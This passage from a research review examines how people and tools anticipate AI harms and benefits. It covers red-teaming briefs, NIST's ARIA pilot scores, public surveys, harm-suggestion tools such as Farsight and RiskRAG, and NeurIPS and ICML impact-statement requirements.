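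A bigger limitation for risk assessment is that nobody measured the analysts' forecasts. Heerma van Voss and colleagues point out that confirmation bias can make people overestimate or underestimate a risk, depending on their prior beliefs. American analysts who decided early on that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction overestimated a danger, while a developer who expects a product to be safe would underestimate one. The trial doesn't show whether the analysts' estimates were too high or too low, or whether training made them more accurate. That would require comparing forecasts by trained and untrained analysts with what happened over the following years.

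### How instructions steer an AI red team

Red teaming began in military war games and spread to cybersecurity before AI developers adopted it, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers describe the work as imitating real attacks on complete systems. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and Sinha surveyed the early exercises and found that people used the term for very different activities. They warned that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk came close to "security theater".

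A red team works from a brief, the instructions that tell it what to look for. If the brief for the hospital's assistant is about stealing patient records, the team could run an excellent security test without ever entering the symptoms of a 78-year-old woman with diabetes, whose injury involves no attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical vulnerabilities, which would leave out most harms of this kind.

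*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and finds that their instructions varied widely. Some just told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and divided it into categories. The researchers then took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. An AI system wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers tried each attack on five models, for 22,500 attempts in all.

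Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad type of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions defined the harm. The researchers varied the type and detail of the harm directly, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other differences between those texts could explain the results for examples and definitions.

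Feffer and colleagues conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". Their review supports this more directly than their experiment does, because a success rate measures how often testers produced a harm named in the instructions, not how many unnamed harms they discovered. The testers were also AI systems, and people might follow the same instructions less literally.

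### Red-team and ordinary-use instructions on the same systems

All 45 versions asked for harm, so they can't show what a red-team brief adds over a neutral one. Controlled experiments on that question are hard to find. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest equivalent, a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, for planning meals, planning trips or discussing television series without revealing the plot.

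NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* sets out three kinds of test. Model testing uses a fixed set of prompts to confirm that an application does what it is supposed to do. In red teaming, people try to make the application fail. In field testing, people use it normally, so that good and bad effects can both appear. For example, red teamers tried to get recipes containing forbidden ingredients from a meal planner, while field testers planned a meal around their own diets.

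In its report on the pilot, NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk:

| Type of test | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each application did worst on a different type of test. The meal planner's highest (worst) score came from eight scripted requests, including one from someone with a nut allergy and another for a guest with coeliac disease. Ordinary but difficult requests were apparently enough to expose its problems. The scores are only roughly comparable, because they include questionnaires that differed between red teamers and field testers.

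NIST's annotators also judged whether each application had broken its rules, and the scores were higher in red teaming than in field testing for all three: 3.9 against 3.4 for the trip planner, 5.4 against 3.3 for the television guide and 4.2 against 2.5 for the meal planner. We would expect this if a red-team brief brings out more failures. But NIST hadn't yet built measurement uncertainty into the scores, and three examples from a pilot could differ by chance. NIST also counted refusing to give permitted information as a broken rule, so some of the failures were merely unhelpful answers.

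NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations in September 2026, so better comparisons may follow. But even the field testers had no instruction to look for benefits. They rated whether the application was helpful and whether they trusted it. To test the benefit-harm asymmetry, researchers would need to randomly assign some testers to search for unexpected benefits, with as much time and encouragement as the red team.

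### The testers' backgrounds

Feffer and colleagues reviewed exercises whose testers ranged from paid online workers to licensed professionals. Their own experiment kept the testers' expertise fixed, so it can't show how much expertise matters. There is a good argument that it does, because a tester has to recognise a failure as well as produce one. NIST asks its red teamers whether it was obvious when an application had broken a rule. Anyone would notice peanuts in a recipe for someone with a nut allergy. But if the assistant gives a low ranking to an elderly patient who feels sick and tired, a security engineer may think that sensible, while an emergency nurse would ask why nobody had ordered a heart trace. The nurse might not notice that the assistant was exposing other patients' records.

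The fault-tree experiments offer some indirect support, since the mechanics did better than the students but still overlooked most of the missing causes. A red team of only experienced nurses could likewise share the profession's blind spots, so a mixed team is probably safer.

### When a red team finds nothing

A test that finds no failures can support a limited claim about how often they occur. Suppose testers try the ranking assistant on 300 patients drawn at random from the hospital's records, and it ranks all of them properly. If it really misranked 1% of patients, the chance of this result would be

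0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The true error rate is therefore probably below about 1%. In a department that sees 50,000 patients a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 500 errors a year. If an error affects one patient in 10,000, the test would miss it 97% of the time, and it would then affect about five patients a year.

The result is even weaker evidence about small groups. If the 300 patients include only two older women whose heart attacks cause no chest pain, the assistant could misrank half of all such women and still have a 25% chance of ranking both correctly.

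This calculation doesn't apply directly to red teams, because they choose cases they expect to fail instead of sampling at random. If skilled testers search hard for one kind of failure and find none, that can be better evidence than a random sample of the same size, but nobody can convert it into an error rate. It also provides almost no evidence about failures the testers weren't asked to look for. To interpret a system card that reports no serious findings, readers would need to know the testers' instructions, their backgrounds, and how long they worked. In the exercises Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the time ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. NIST's questionnaire also covers the number of attempts and successes, and whether testers saw harmful results outside their assigned scenario.

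### Implausible harms

One objection to these methods is that people who have to find harm will report something, however far-fetched. A red team at the hospital might warn that a rival will pay healthy people to fake chest pain and fill the waiting room. Such warnings take time to investigate and, like other atypical examples, could make the system look safer than it is.

Supporters of red teaming can reply that someone can filter the list afterwards. There is good reason to collect ideas before judging them, since reviewers can delete a silly harm in a minute but can't evaluate one that nobody wrote down. Filtering works only if the reviewers can tell which harms are silly, and developers who want the project to go ahead may delete real ones. Even on the simple question of whether an application had broken its rules, NIST's annotators were unable to decide in 111 of 741 cases (15%).

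Discarding stories that feel implausible would be especially risky, because serious accidents often sound far-fetched beforehand. Before the Browns Ferry fire, a reviewer might well have deleted a story in which one fire disables five separate cooling systems. It would be better to check the individual steps, such as whether the cables run close together or whether the training records include heart attacks without chest pain. When a red team has already produced failures, ordinary users can try the system to see whether they run into the same ones. A failure that took a specialist two weeks to produce may still matter if someone has a motive to repeat it, but one that ordinary users run into by accident will probably happen far more often.

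## Studies of people assessing AI systems

Researchers have also studied people who assess AI systems, including members of the public, students, computer scientists and technology company staff. These studies show that some prompts help people name more harms, and that many computer scientists don't look for harms until someone requires them to. They provide much less evidence on whether harms are harder to think of than benefits, because researchers asked participants for both in very few of the studies.

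### A public survey on benefits and harms

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, came closest to a direct comparison. They surveyed 295 people in the United States through an online platform, choosing them to cover a range of ages and ethnic groups. The survey took about 25 minutes and had five stages:

1. Participants read about two imaginary technologies, one similar to the chatbots of the time and the other five to ten years more advanced.
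2. They listed tasks that each technology could do, then chose the task they thought it would change most.
3. They described how using AI for this task would benefit people, then how misuse could cause harm, and then how poor performance could.
4. They imagined that nobody ever used AI for the task, and described the harms and then the benefits of doing without it.
5. They decided whether developers should build the application.

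The researchers sorted the written answers into themes, coding about a quarter by hand and using GPT-4 for the rest. One answer could contain several themes, so adding up the published percentages for each question gives the average number of themes per answer:

| Question, in the order asked | Most common theme | Themes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of using AI | Freeing people's time and helping them grow (52.5%) | 2.1 |
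| Harms from misuse | Social and psychological effects (35.3%) | 1.6 |
| Harms from poor performance | Economic effects (33.6%) | 1.7 |
| Harms of doing without AI | Limits on human potential (32.9%) | 1.6 |
| Benefits of doing without AI | Human growth and potential (43.4%) | 1.2 |

Participants mentioned more themes on average when describing the benefits of AI than when answering either question about its harms. But they mentioned the fewest when answering the last question, which was also about benefits. They may have been getting tired, or they may have had less to say about a world without the application. The researchers also used a different set of themes for most of the questions, so the averages are only roughly comparable.

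Mun and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the questions could have affected the answers. They report the time for the whole survey but not for each answer, so the study can't show whether benefits came to mind more easily. Participants had also chosen a task for the AI before they reached the first question about its effects, so they already had most of what they needed to describe a benefit. A team that has just described its product's purpose on an assessment form is in a similar position.

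Nearly everyone could think of some harm. Participants said there would be none in only 1.7% of answers about misuse and 3.7% of those about poor performance. Some harms were very vague, such as "More people would be hurt", and 11.5% of answers about poor performance included a general harm like this. But 31.5% of answers about benefits mentioned general efficiency, which is also not very specific.

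People found it harder to see harm in doing without AI, and 16.6% said there would be none, although most participants had just described what the application would do for people. Mun and colleagues suggest that such harms often don't exist or are harder to imagine. People may also not think of missing out on something new as a harm. For example, a patient who waits forty minutes because a hospital never bought a ranking assistant is no worse off than before.

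Most participants (83%) thought developers should build the application they had chosen. This decision was most strongly related to the perceived harms of not building it, and had no significant relationship with the perceived harms of building it. When the researchers accounted for how confident participants were in their answers, the perceived harms of building it were also related to the decision, but less strongly than those of not building it. This resembles the essay experiments, in which students described bad outcomes in detail and then largely ignored them. It could also reflect a general liking for AI that influenced both the ratings and the decision.

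### Why students' answers stayed vague

In the classroom study of impact assessment templates, Johnson and Heidari asked students about the templates' main limitations. The students' answers suggest several reasons why an assessment can stay vague even when people try to complete it properly.

The students worked in teams of three or four and played the roles of a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Half of the teams assessed a video chatbot that users could adapt to almost any purpose. The others assessed the same technology as a tool for first-round job interviews.

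Many students said they didn't know enough about the product, which the researchers had described in one paragraph. One team had to make "a lot of assumptions" about how people would use it and how the company would develop it. Others lacked the legal or technical knowledge to understand the questions. Teams with the general-purpose chatbot also struggled because the possible harms depended on which industry adopted it.

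Students also blamed the forms. One who had used the Canadian template complained that its questions were vague and didn't cover possible harms. Open questions relied on the team's creativity, and yes-or-no questions left no room for detail. These explanations are untested, and some of the complaints may be due to the artificial exercise. A real product team would know more about its product, though perhaps not much more when it has only an idea.

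Missing information makes benefits harder to describe too, but probably to a lesser extent than harms. A reader can learn what a company hopes an interview chatbot will do from a one-paragraph description, but not which applicants the chatbot will misunderstand or whether a recruiter will check its decisions.

Completing a template changed what students wrote. No student had listed job losses as a main concern beforehand, but some did afterward, and more students suggested ways to prevent harm. The US government's template was the only one of the three that had a question about children, and several students who used it became concerned about them.

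The students also rated their excitement and concern about generative AI on five-point scales. Average excitement fell slightly, from 4.11 to 3.94, and average concern rose from 4.00 to 4.32. Johnson and Heidari think concern may have changed more because the templates deal mainly with negative effects. But no group discussed the product without a template, so the discussion alone could have made students more worried.

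### Why computer scientists seldom look for harms

A developer who lists no harms may have failed to think of any, or may never have tried. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. The interviewers defined these consequences as both good and bad but focused their analysis on the bad ones, so the interviews can't show whether researchers find unexpected benefits easier to foresee than harms.

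All 20 researchers thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. They did it when a grant application, an ethics review or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. Eighteen described unintended consequences of their own research, so lack of experience doesn't explain why they weren't proactive.

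Some barriers arose because researchers could not foresee the consequences of their work. Researchers said they had no method for thinking about consequences, and none reported using the existing brainstorming tools. One language technology researcher found it extremely difficult to predict problems without seeing a system in use. That researcher's team had released a demonstration expecting few people to try it, and received over a million inputs designed to make it fail. Junior researchers often relied on their supervisors to spot problems. Several participants said they needed colleagues with different backgrounds, and one recalled that a team without them had built something users found deeply offensive.

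Other barriers would remain even if researchers could foresee every harm. Universities reward frequent publication, and thinking about consequences takes time away from it. One participant said they wanted to keep going and get results instead of stopping to think about what might happen. Researchers also have an incentive to be positive in grant applications, because they want the money. Publishing practices also make it harder to learn from mistakes. Two researchers who discovered harmful consequences after publication found that they couldn't amend their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new work.

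Some researchers didn't think anticipating harms was their job. They expected the university's ethics board to catch problems, although in the United States such boards review risks to a study's participants, not its later effects on society. Others thought their work was too far from a finished product to hurt anyone. This surprised Do and colleagues, because they had chosen applied researchers, and nine of the 20 had released systems to the public.

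Good intentions were another reason not to look for harms. One professor said that her research was meant to reduce an existing problem, so it made no sense to worry about negative consequences. She might have been able to think of several harms, but she saw no need to try because of the benefit she intended.

Interviews can't establish how much each barrier matters, because "I had no time" is easier to admit than "I couldn't think of anything" or "I didn't care". Still, indifference doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Thirteen of the 18 researchers who had experienced unintended consequences said these had affected their later decisions, and three of them had abandoned a project or idea.

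The remedy depends on what keeps people from anticipating harms. A list of past accidents could help someone who can't think of any, but it won't help a researcher who has no time to read it. Giving that researcher a week and making the work count towards promotion might be enough, without any new method. Neither remedy would help much with someone who believes that considering harm is the ethics board's responsibility.

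### Tools that suggest harms

Several research groups have built tools that suggest harms to developers, mostly using language models. According to *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), the tools are meant to guide people with realistic examples and broaden the range of consequences they consider. The tools can supply ideas and save time, so they address more than one of the barriers that Do and colleagues describe.

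AHA!, which Buçinca and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a planned use of an AI system, lists the people who might be affected, and generates short stories about how the system's failures could harm them. *RiskLens* (2026) describes two related tools. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act, while BLIP collects undesirable consequences of digital technology from online articles.

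Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) report in *Farsight* that AHA!'s developers evaluated it by interviewing researchers who specialise in responsible AI. Such interviews can show whether specialists find the tool's examples useful, but not whether ordinary developers think of more harms with it than without it.

Wang and colleagues tested this for their own tool, Farsight. It works inside the software that people use to write prompts, the instructions for a language model. When someone writes a prompt for a new application, Farsight finds news reports about similar AI accidents. It also generates possible uses, the people each use could affect, and the harms to each group. Users can edit and add to this material. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, shows the reports and a few examples without the interactive part.

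The evaluation involved 42 Google employees, about half of them software engineers. Each spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. They then assessed a system that detects abusive text, using one of three aids: Farsight, Farsight Lite, or a guide that combined Microsoft's advice on imagining harms with a published list of 20 types of harm. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Comparing the first and last lists shows whether people had learned something they could use on their own.

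On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the last exercise than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.0 more. Those who had used the guide listed 0.1 fewer. The researchers suspect the guide was so demanding that some people had less energy for the last exercise.

The variety of harms participants considered seems to have increased as well. At first, most participants started with technical faults, such as a wrong summary. After using any of the three aids, more of them started by considering who would use the system and for what. Farsight had the largest effect on how many considered people who don't use the system, or harms that lead to further harms. For example, it suggested that a personnel department might use the abusive-text detector to screen job applicants. One participant then realised that unfair rejections could also damage the company's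 efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

It is much less clear whether the quality of the harms participants described improved. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, judged how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which aid the participant had used. The average ratings didn't change significantly. But the raters barely agreed, with agreement scores of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, the three raters who scored that harm rated its likelihood 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. With ratings this inconsistent, a real improvement or decline in quality could easily have gone unnoticed.

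The participants' accounts support the idea that many harms depend on unfamiliar people. Their most common difficulty was imagining how different people would use a system, and several found it hard to put themselves in someone else's position. Many had never tried to imagine harms from an AI product before. A few found doing so unpleasant, and one thought people generally don't like thinking about bad things. Discomfort could make someone stop looking for harms early, even if they had plenty of time and no reason to hide anything.

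Govers and colleagues built a brainstorming aid that instructs a language model to produce one specific risk in under ten words. The instruction gives "Creates bias in the system" as a bad example and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good one. The second is more useful because it identifies a group and a mistake. But ten words leave little room to explain what happens to the applicants or whether anyone would notice, so a developer who accepts the suggestion as it stands has only part of a harm story.

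### Giving people the harms to read

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) instead built a tool, RiskRAG, that writes the list of harms for the developer. It compares a description of an AI model with thousands of published model cards and with descriptions of 649 real incidents. It takes the risks from the closest matches, and a language model adapts them to the new model, links them to likely uses and adds ways to reduce them. The tool ranks risks higher if they have already caused real harm.

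The researchers first checked how well RiskRAG could reproduce the risks in popular model cards. When it drew on the ten most similar cards, it found about three-quarters of the risks. Only about a fifth of the risks it retrieved matched one in the original card. But when the researchers examined the results for ten popular models by hand, they judged most of the retrieved risks to be relevant and missing from the original card.

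In the first user study, 50 developers read a RiskRAG report on one model and the risk sections of the original card for another. They wrote an email asking a manager for permission to use a model, and rated both documents on five-point scales. They gave RiskRAG 4.5 and the original cards 3.4 for covering a wide range of risks, and gave RiskRAG 4.1 and the cards 3.1 for offering clear ways to reduce risks. They did not rate RiskRAG's reports significantly easier to understand or more relevant to the task, but 74% of them preferred the reports.

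The second study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two AI models for a job such as producing subtitles, then read about an incident and the risks of both models, and could change their choice. Three of the researchers scored the participants' written explanations. Developers identified more risks and more ways to reduce them with RiskRAG's reports than with the original cards, and gave better arguments for their choice. Designers also identified more risks and gave better arguments. The media professionals' explanations improved too, but not significantly.

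These results concern how people use a list of risks rather than how they imagine risks themselves. People who read a fuller list can mention more risks without having thought of any on their own. A fuller list may be all a busy developer needs, but the results don't show that the developer would notice a harm missing from it. The researchers also deliberately paired models of similar quality, so there was no right answer, and the study couldn't show whether anyone chose better.

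Reading about the risks made developers and media professionals less confident in their choices. The drop was larger with RiskRAG than with the original cards, but not significantly. As with premortems, lower confidence could mean that people understood the risks better or simply had read more bad news.

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, also gave people a fixed list of harms. They used ChatGPT to generate 40 short scenarios about biased AI in medical diagnosis and hiring, and 251 students each read two of them. For each scenario, the students chose up to two listed harms to a patient, job applicant, developer or organisation. GPT-4 answered the same questions. For one scenario about a diagnostic system too simple for its task, 80% of the answers included damage to the patient's health and well-being.

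The method, called ECHO, can show which harms people associate with a particular fault, but not whether they could have thought of those harms unaided, because the scenario described the fault and the list supplied the harms. Participants also could choose no more than two harms. Tantalaki and colleagues had no comparison group, so there is no evidence that ECHO increases the number, variety or quality of harms people identify. Some students chose violence made possible by technology when the scenario contained none, which suggests that picking harms from a list can produce careless answers as well as useful ones.

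### Differences between assessors

Two groups of assessors can notice different harms without either being better at it. Mun and colleagues compared their participants' answers with published lists of AI harms written by experts. Members of the public raised distrust of institutions and slower progress, which the experts' lists mostly left out or treated in less detail. They seldom mentioned the environmental cost of AI or the working conditions of people who label its training data, both of which the experts covered. A fairer comparison would have experts answer the same survey, since specialists writing a reference list have far more time than the survey's 25 minutes.

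About 86% of respondents thought a technology like the first one should exist, and almost as many thought the more advanced version should, so the survey doesn't support the idea that ordinary people are simply gloomy about AI. But people who take online surveys tend to be comfortable with technology. The questions were also about effects on individuals, and Americans tend to be more hopeful about their own lives than about their country, so a survey about effects on society might have brought out more worries.

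Being responsible for a system could also affect how people assess it. Do and colleagues found that many researchers thought their own work was less likely to cause harm than other people's. Members of the public have no project to defend, but they also lack a developer's knowledge of how the system works. A study could ask developers and members of the public to make timed lists of benefits and harms and give each item a probability. This would distinguish the outcomes people can imagine from those they think are likely.

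Language models need the same test, because developers increasingly use them to draft assessments. A model that lists thirty harms when asked for them might still list mostly benefits when asked what a system will do. The tests of Farsight and RiskRAG can't reveal this, because both tools prompt the model for risks. ECHO can't either, because its analysis combines GPT-4's answers with the students'. If a model favours one side, its suggestions could bias many assessments in the same direction, and comparing those assessments wouldn't expose the error.

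## What researchers write in impact statements

Impact statements show what AI researchers write about their own work, whereas most of those studies asked people to assess systems that someone else had built or invented. Researchers give more attention to benefits than harms, but the gap is fairly modest when a conference asks for both. NeurIPS changed its question after a year, so comparing its papers from before and after the change gives a rough test of how much the wording matters.

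### Papers from before the requirement

Before 2020, researchers could usually publish a machine-learning paper without discussing its social consequences. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 influential papers from that period for a study that became a chapter of her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). Of these papers, 71 explained how the work achieved its technical goal but didn't mention any need in society. Another 28 named such a need, but only 3 of them rigorously justified its connection to the research. Only 2 papers mentioned possible negative impacts, and only 1 of those discussed them.

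Papers that named a social need outnumbered papers that mentioned a harm by 14 to 1. This is weak evidence about what authors could imagine, because they have to persuade reviewers that their work is worth publishing, which gives them a reason to name a need but not a harm. Naming a need also takes little effort, and 16 of the papers did so without explaining how the research would help. Authors mostly emphasised technical qualities such as performance (87 papers) and efficiency (73).

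### The 2020 statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required an impact statement with every paper and said that authors "should take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes." The statement didn't count towards the page limit. Official guidance was brief, and researchers with very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out.

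To compare benefits with harms, the researchers counted words similar in meaning to "positive" and "negative", leaving out any that the author had negated. They did the same for "strength" and "limitation":

| Words similar to | Statements with at least one | Average number per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 4.6 |
| Negative | 80% | 3.6 |
| Strength | 60% | 1.3 |
| Limitation | 37% | 0.6 |

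These figures imply that between 70% and 80% of statements had both a positive and a negative word, and that between 10% and 20% had only positive ones. Ashurst and colleagues call the method a crude proxy. An author who writes that a technique could be used in healthcare probably means this as a benefit, but the sentence may contain no positive word. A warning about surveillance may likewise contain no negative word. The researchers also didn't measure how much of each statement was about benefits and how much was about harms.

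Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the same statements in random order. Nanayakkara sorted excerpts into themes, checked the themes with her co-authors, and stopped when further statements added little new. Some authors left out harms, and others denied that there were any. One team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Still others described benefits at length and added a short caveat near the end. For example, the statement in a paper on reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error, ended with the caveat that its method, like any other of this kind, could have military uses.

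Nanayakkara and colleagues didn't count how many statements followed each of these patterns, so their study supports the word counts but doesn't show how large the imbalance was. They did count how often authors raised each subject, whether as a benefit or a harm. Efficiency was the most common (30% of statements), followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%).

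Many of the benefits were vague. Authors often presented a faster or more accurate method as a good outcome without explaining who would gain from it. Some descriptions of harms were much more specific about who was at risk and why. One statement was about polygenic scores, which use many genetic differences to predict a person's traits or risk of disease. According to the statement, the scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies involve them, and so could make health disparities worse. Authors may mention benefits more often than harms without describing them in more detail.

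Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 statements and also noticed that some authors had too narrow an idea of harm. These authors considered only war, government misuse or mass disaster, and overlooked serious harm to individuals. Some papers on fairness didn't acknowledge that their own methods could have unintended effects. Other statements were better, such as one that considered people who do low-paid online work reviewing and labeling data. The 35 papers were those already available online before the conference, so they may not be typical.

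### The 2021 change as a natural experiment

For 2021, NeurIPS replaced the required statement with a checklist that asked, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" If this had been the only change, comparing the two years would show how much the wording matters. But the organisers changed almost everything else as well:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes to discuss | Positive and negative | Negative |
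| Status | Required | Encouraged |
| Place in the paper | Separate section | Anywhere |
| Page limit | Did not count | Counted, with one extra page for this and other new requirements |
| Guidance | Brief | Examples of harms and of people affected |
| Rejection | Not because of the statement alone | Possible on ethical grounds |
| Accepted papers with a statement | About 90% | 33% |

The 2021 figure in the last row comes from *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022). They searched 2,334 papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and found a discussion in 768. They then read twelve of the remaining papers and found no discussions that the search had missed. Twelve is a small sample, but even if a fifth of the remaining papers contained a discussion, fewer than half of all papers would have one.

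Asking only about harms apparently didn't lead more authors to discuss them. In 2020, 80% of statements contained at least one negative word, but in 2021 only a third of papers had a statement, most likely because authors no longer had to write one. Any discussion of harm also had to share space with experiments and proofs.

The wording may still have affected what researchers wrote. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of the 2021 statements and found that 84 (36%) discussed positive impacts, usually alongside negative ones, even though the conference had asked only about negative impacts. In 2020, 90% of statements contained a positive word. The difference suggests that benefits were prominent in 2020 partly because the question asked for them, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the 2020 figure comes from a word count and the 2021 figure from human readers.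 Researchers who wrote an optional statement may also have been more concerned about harm to begin with. A conference could isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning authors one of the two questions and keeping its other rules the same.

### Why authors leave harms out

Boyarskaya and colleagues suspect failures of imagination, and the 2021 statements provide some support. Authors repeatedly named a few familiar harms, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos), fake news and surveillance. They described malicious misuse in 33 of the 231 statements, and warned about using the method in the wrong way or setting in 41. They suggested how to reduce a harm in only 26, and had taken steps to do so in only 5.

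Better evidence comes from nanoscience. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a British funding competition in which researchers had to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future effects on society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had felt "out of their depth" and didn't know how to assess impacts. The applicants who considered larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines. The form asked specifically about risks, so a question about benefits can't have distracted the applicants. But they were also asking for money, so some may have kept larger worries to themselves.

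Authors may not spend long enough on their impact statements to find out what consequences they can imagine. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2020. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the great majority finished their statement in under two hours, and nearly half in under an hour.

Other authors recognised a harm but treated it as someone else's responsibility, as many computer scientists also did in interviews. Liu and colleagues found that these authors commonly told practitioners to take care without explaining how, argued that their paper had the same problems as every other paper in its area, or left the matter to future research. One team wrote that clustering methods, which sort data into groups, generally have problems with fairness and privacy, but that it did not expect its own work to add new ones. This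 could well be true of each paper even if the research area as a whole does a lot of harm.

Theoretical researchers often wrote that their work had no foreseeable consequences. In 2020, researchers opted out in about a quarter of papers on theory and on optimisation, compared with 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Many of them were probably right that their work had no particular foreseeable harm, and the conference explicitly allowed them to opt out. But about three-quarters of theory papers had a statement anyway. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 9% of all authors in their sample said that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences, while 10% described indirect or potential ones. Researchers can evidently think of consequences even when their work is far from any product, though that distance gives them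 an acceptable reason not to try.

### Incentives and the fear of rejection

Researchers may also omit harms because they expect to be penalised for mentioning them. Prunkl and colleagues point out that emphasising the benefits of research was already normal, and that companies have commercial and legal reasons to play down risks. About 38% of the 2020 papers had at least one author from industry. Researchers were also used to writing impact statements for grant applications. Funders usually ask how a project will benefit the public, so applicants have little reason to mention harm. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some NeurIPS authors confused the new requirement with the one from funders.

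NeurIPS said that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but also that it might reject papers for ethical reasons. An author could reasonably have worried that an honest account of misuse would attract an ethics review. The risk turned out to be tiny, though authors couldn't have known the numbers when they wrote their statements. The conference received over 9,000 submissions in 2020. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

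Fear of rejection can also make authors acknowledge harms. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied ICLR, a large AI conference that publishes its reviews and rejected papers. Reviewers there can flag a paper for ethical concerns. The researchers found 446 papers that had received a flag, been rejected or withdrawn, and later appeared elsewhere. They compared the two versions of each:

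| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly to the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| To methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In 25 cases the researchers also read the full exchange between authors and reviewers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left these concessions out of the next version, which different reviewers would read.

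This is unusually direct evidence that authors can know about a concern and still leave it out. In the 217 papers with no change, a reviewer had already told the authors about the problem, so failure of imagination can't explain why they didn't address it. Some authors may have thought the reviewer was wrong, and some concerns were about matters like consent and data rather than future harms. Nishi and colleagues could also have missed authors who took a flag so seriously that they abandoned the project.

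Outside reviewers sometimes noticed harms that authors hadn't mentioned. In Liu and colleagues' collection of 96 ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, one reviewer warned that marketers and police could violate privacy with a method for identifying people from a few of their decisions. Another complained that a paper had largely ignored its possible negative implications. The authors disputed this but promised to add a discussion of social robotics and surveillance. The published exchange doesn't show whether they had thought of these applications before the complaint.

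### Current rules and stock sentences

Conferences have continued to change what they ask authors. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, asked only about negative impacts in its *ICML 2023 Paper Guidelines*. For 2026, ICML requires a statement on ethical aspects and future social consequences, in a separate section that doesn't count towards the page limit. Authors who see nothing unusual to report may copy a ready-made statement that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

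This text makes it almost impossible to tell why an author lists no harms, because someone who thought for a week and found nothing new can paste in the same sentences as someone who never considered the question. ICML encourages authors to think about whether their work needs more discussion, and warns that the sentences will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper. Its 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), also tells reviewers to reward authors for discussing potential negative impacts. A published count of papers that use the ready-made text is hard to find, although a simple text search would produce one.

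NeurIPS (2026) does not require a separate section on societal impacts. Its handbook tells authors to consider potential negative impacts, which they may discuss anywhere in the paper within the page limit. But the checklist, as reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), again asks whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts". Authors who answer "No" or "N/A" (not applicable) should explain why. The guidelines give examples of harms but not of benefits.

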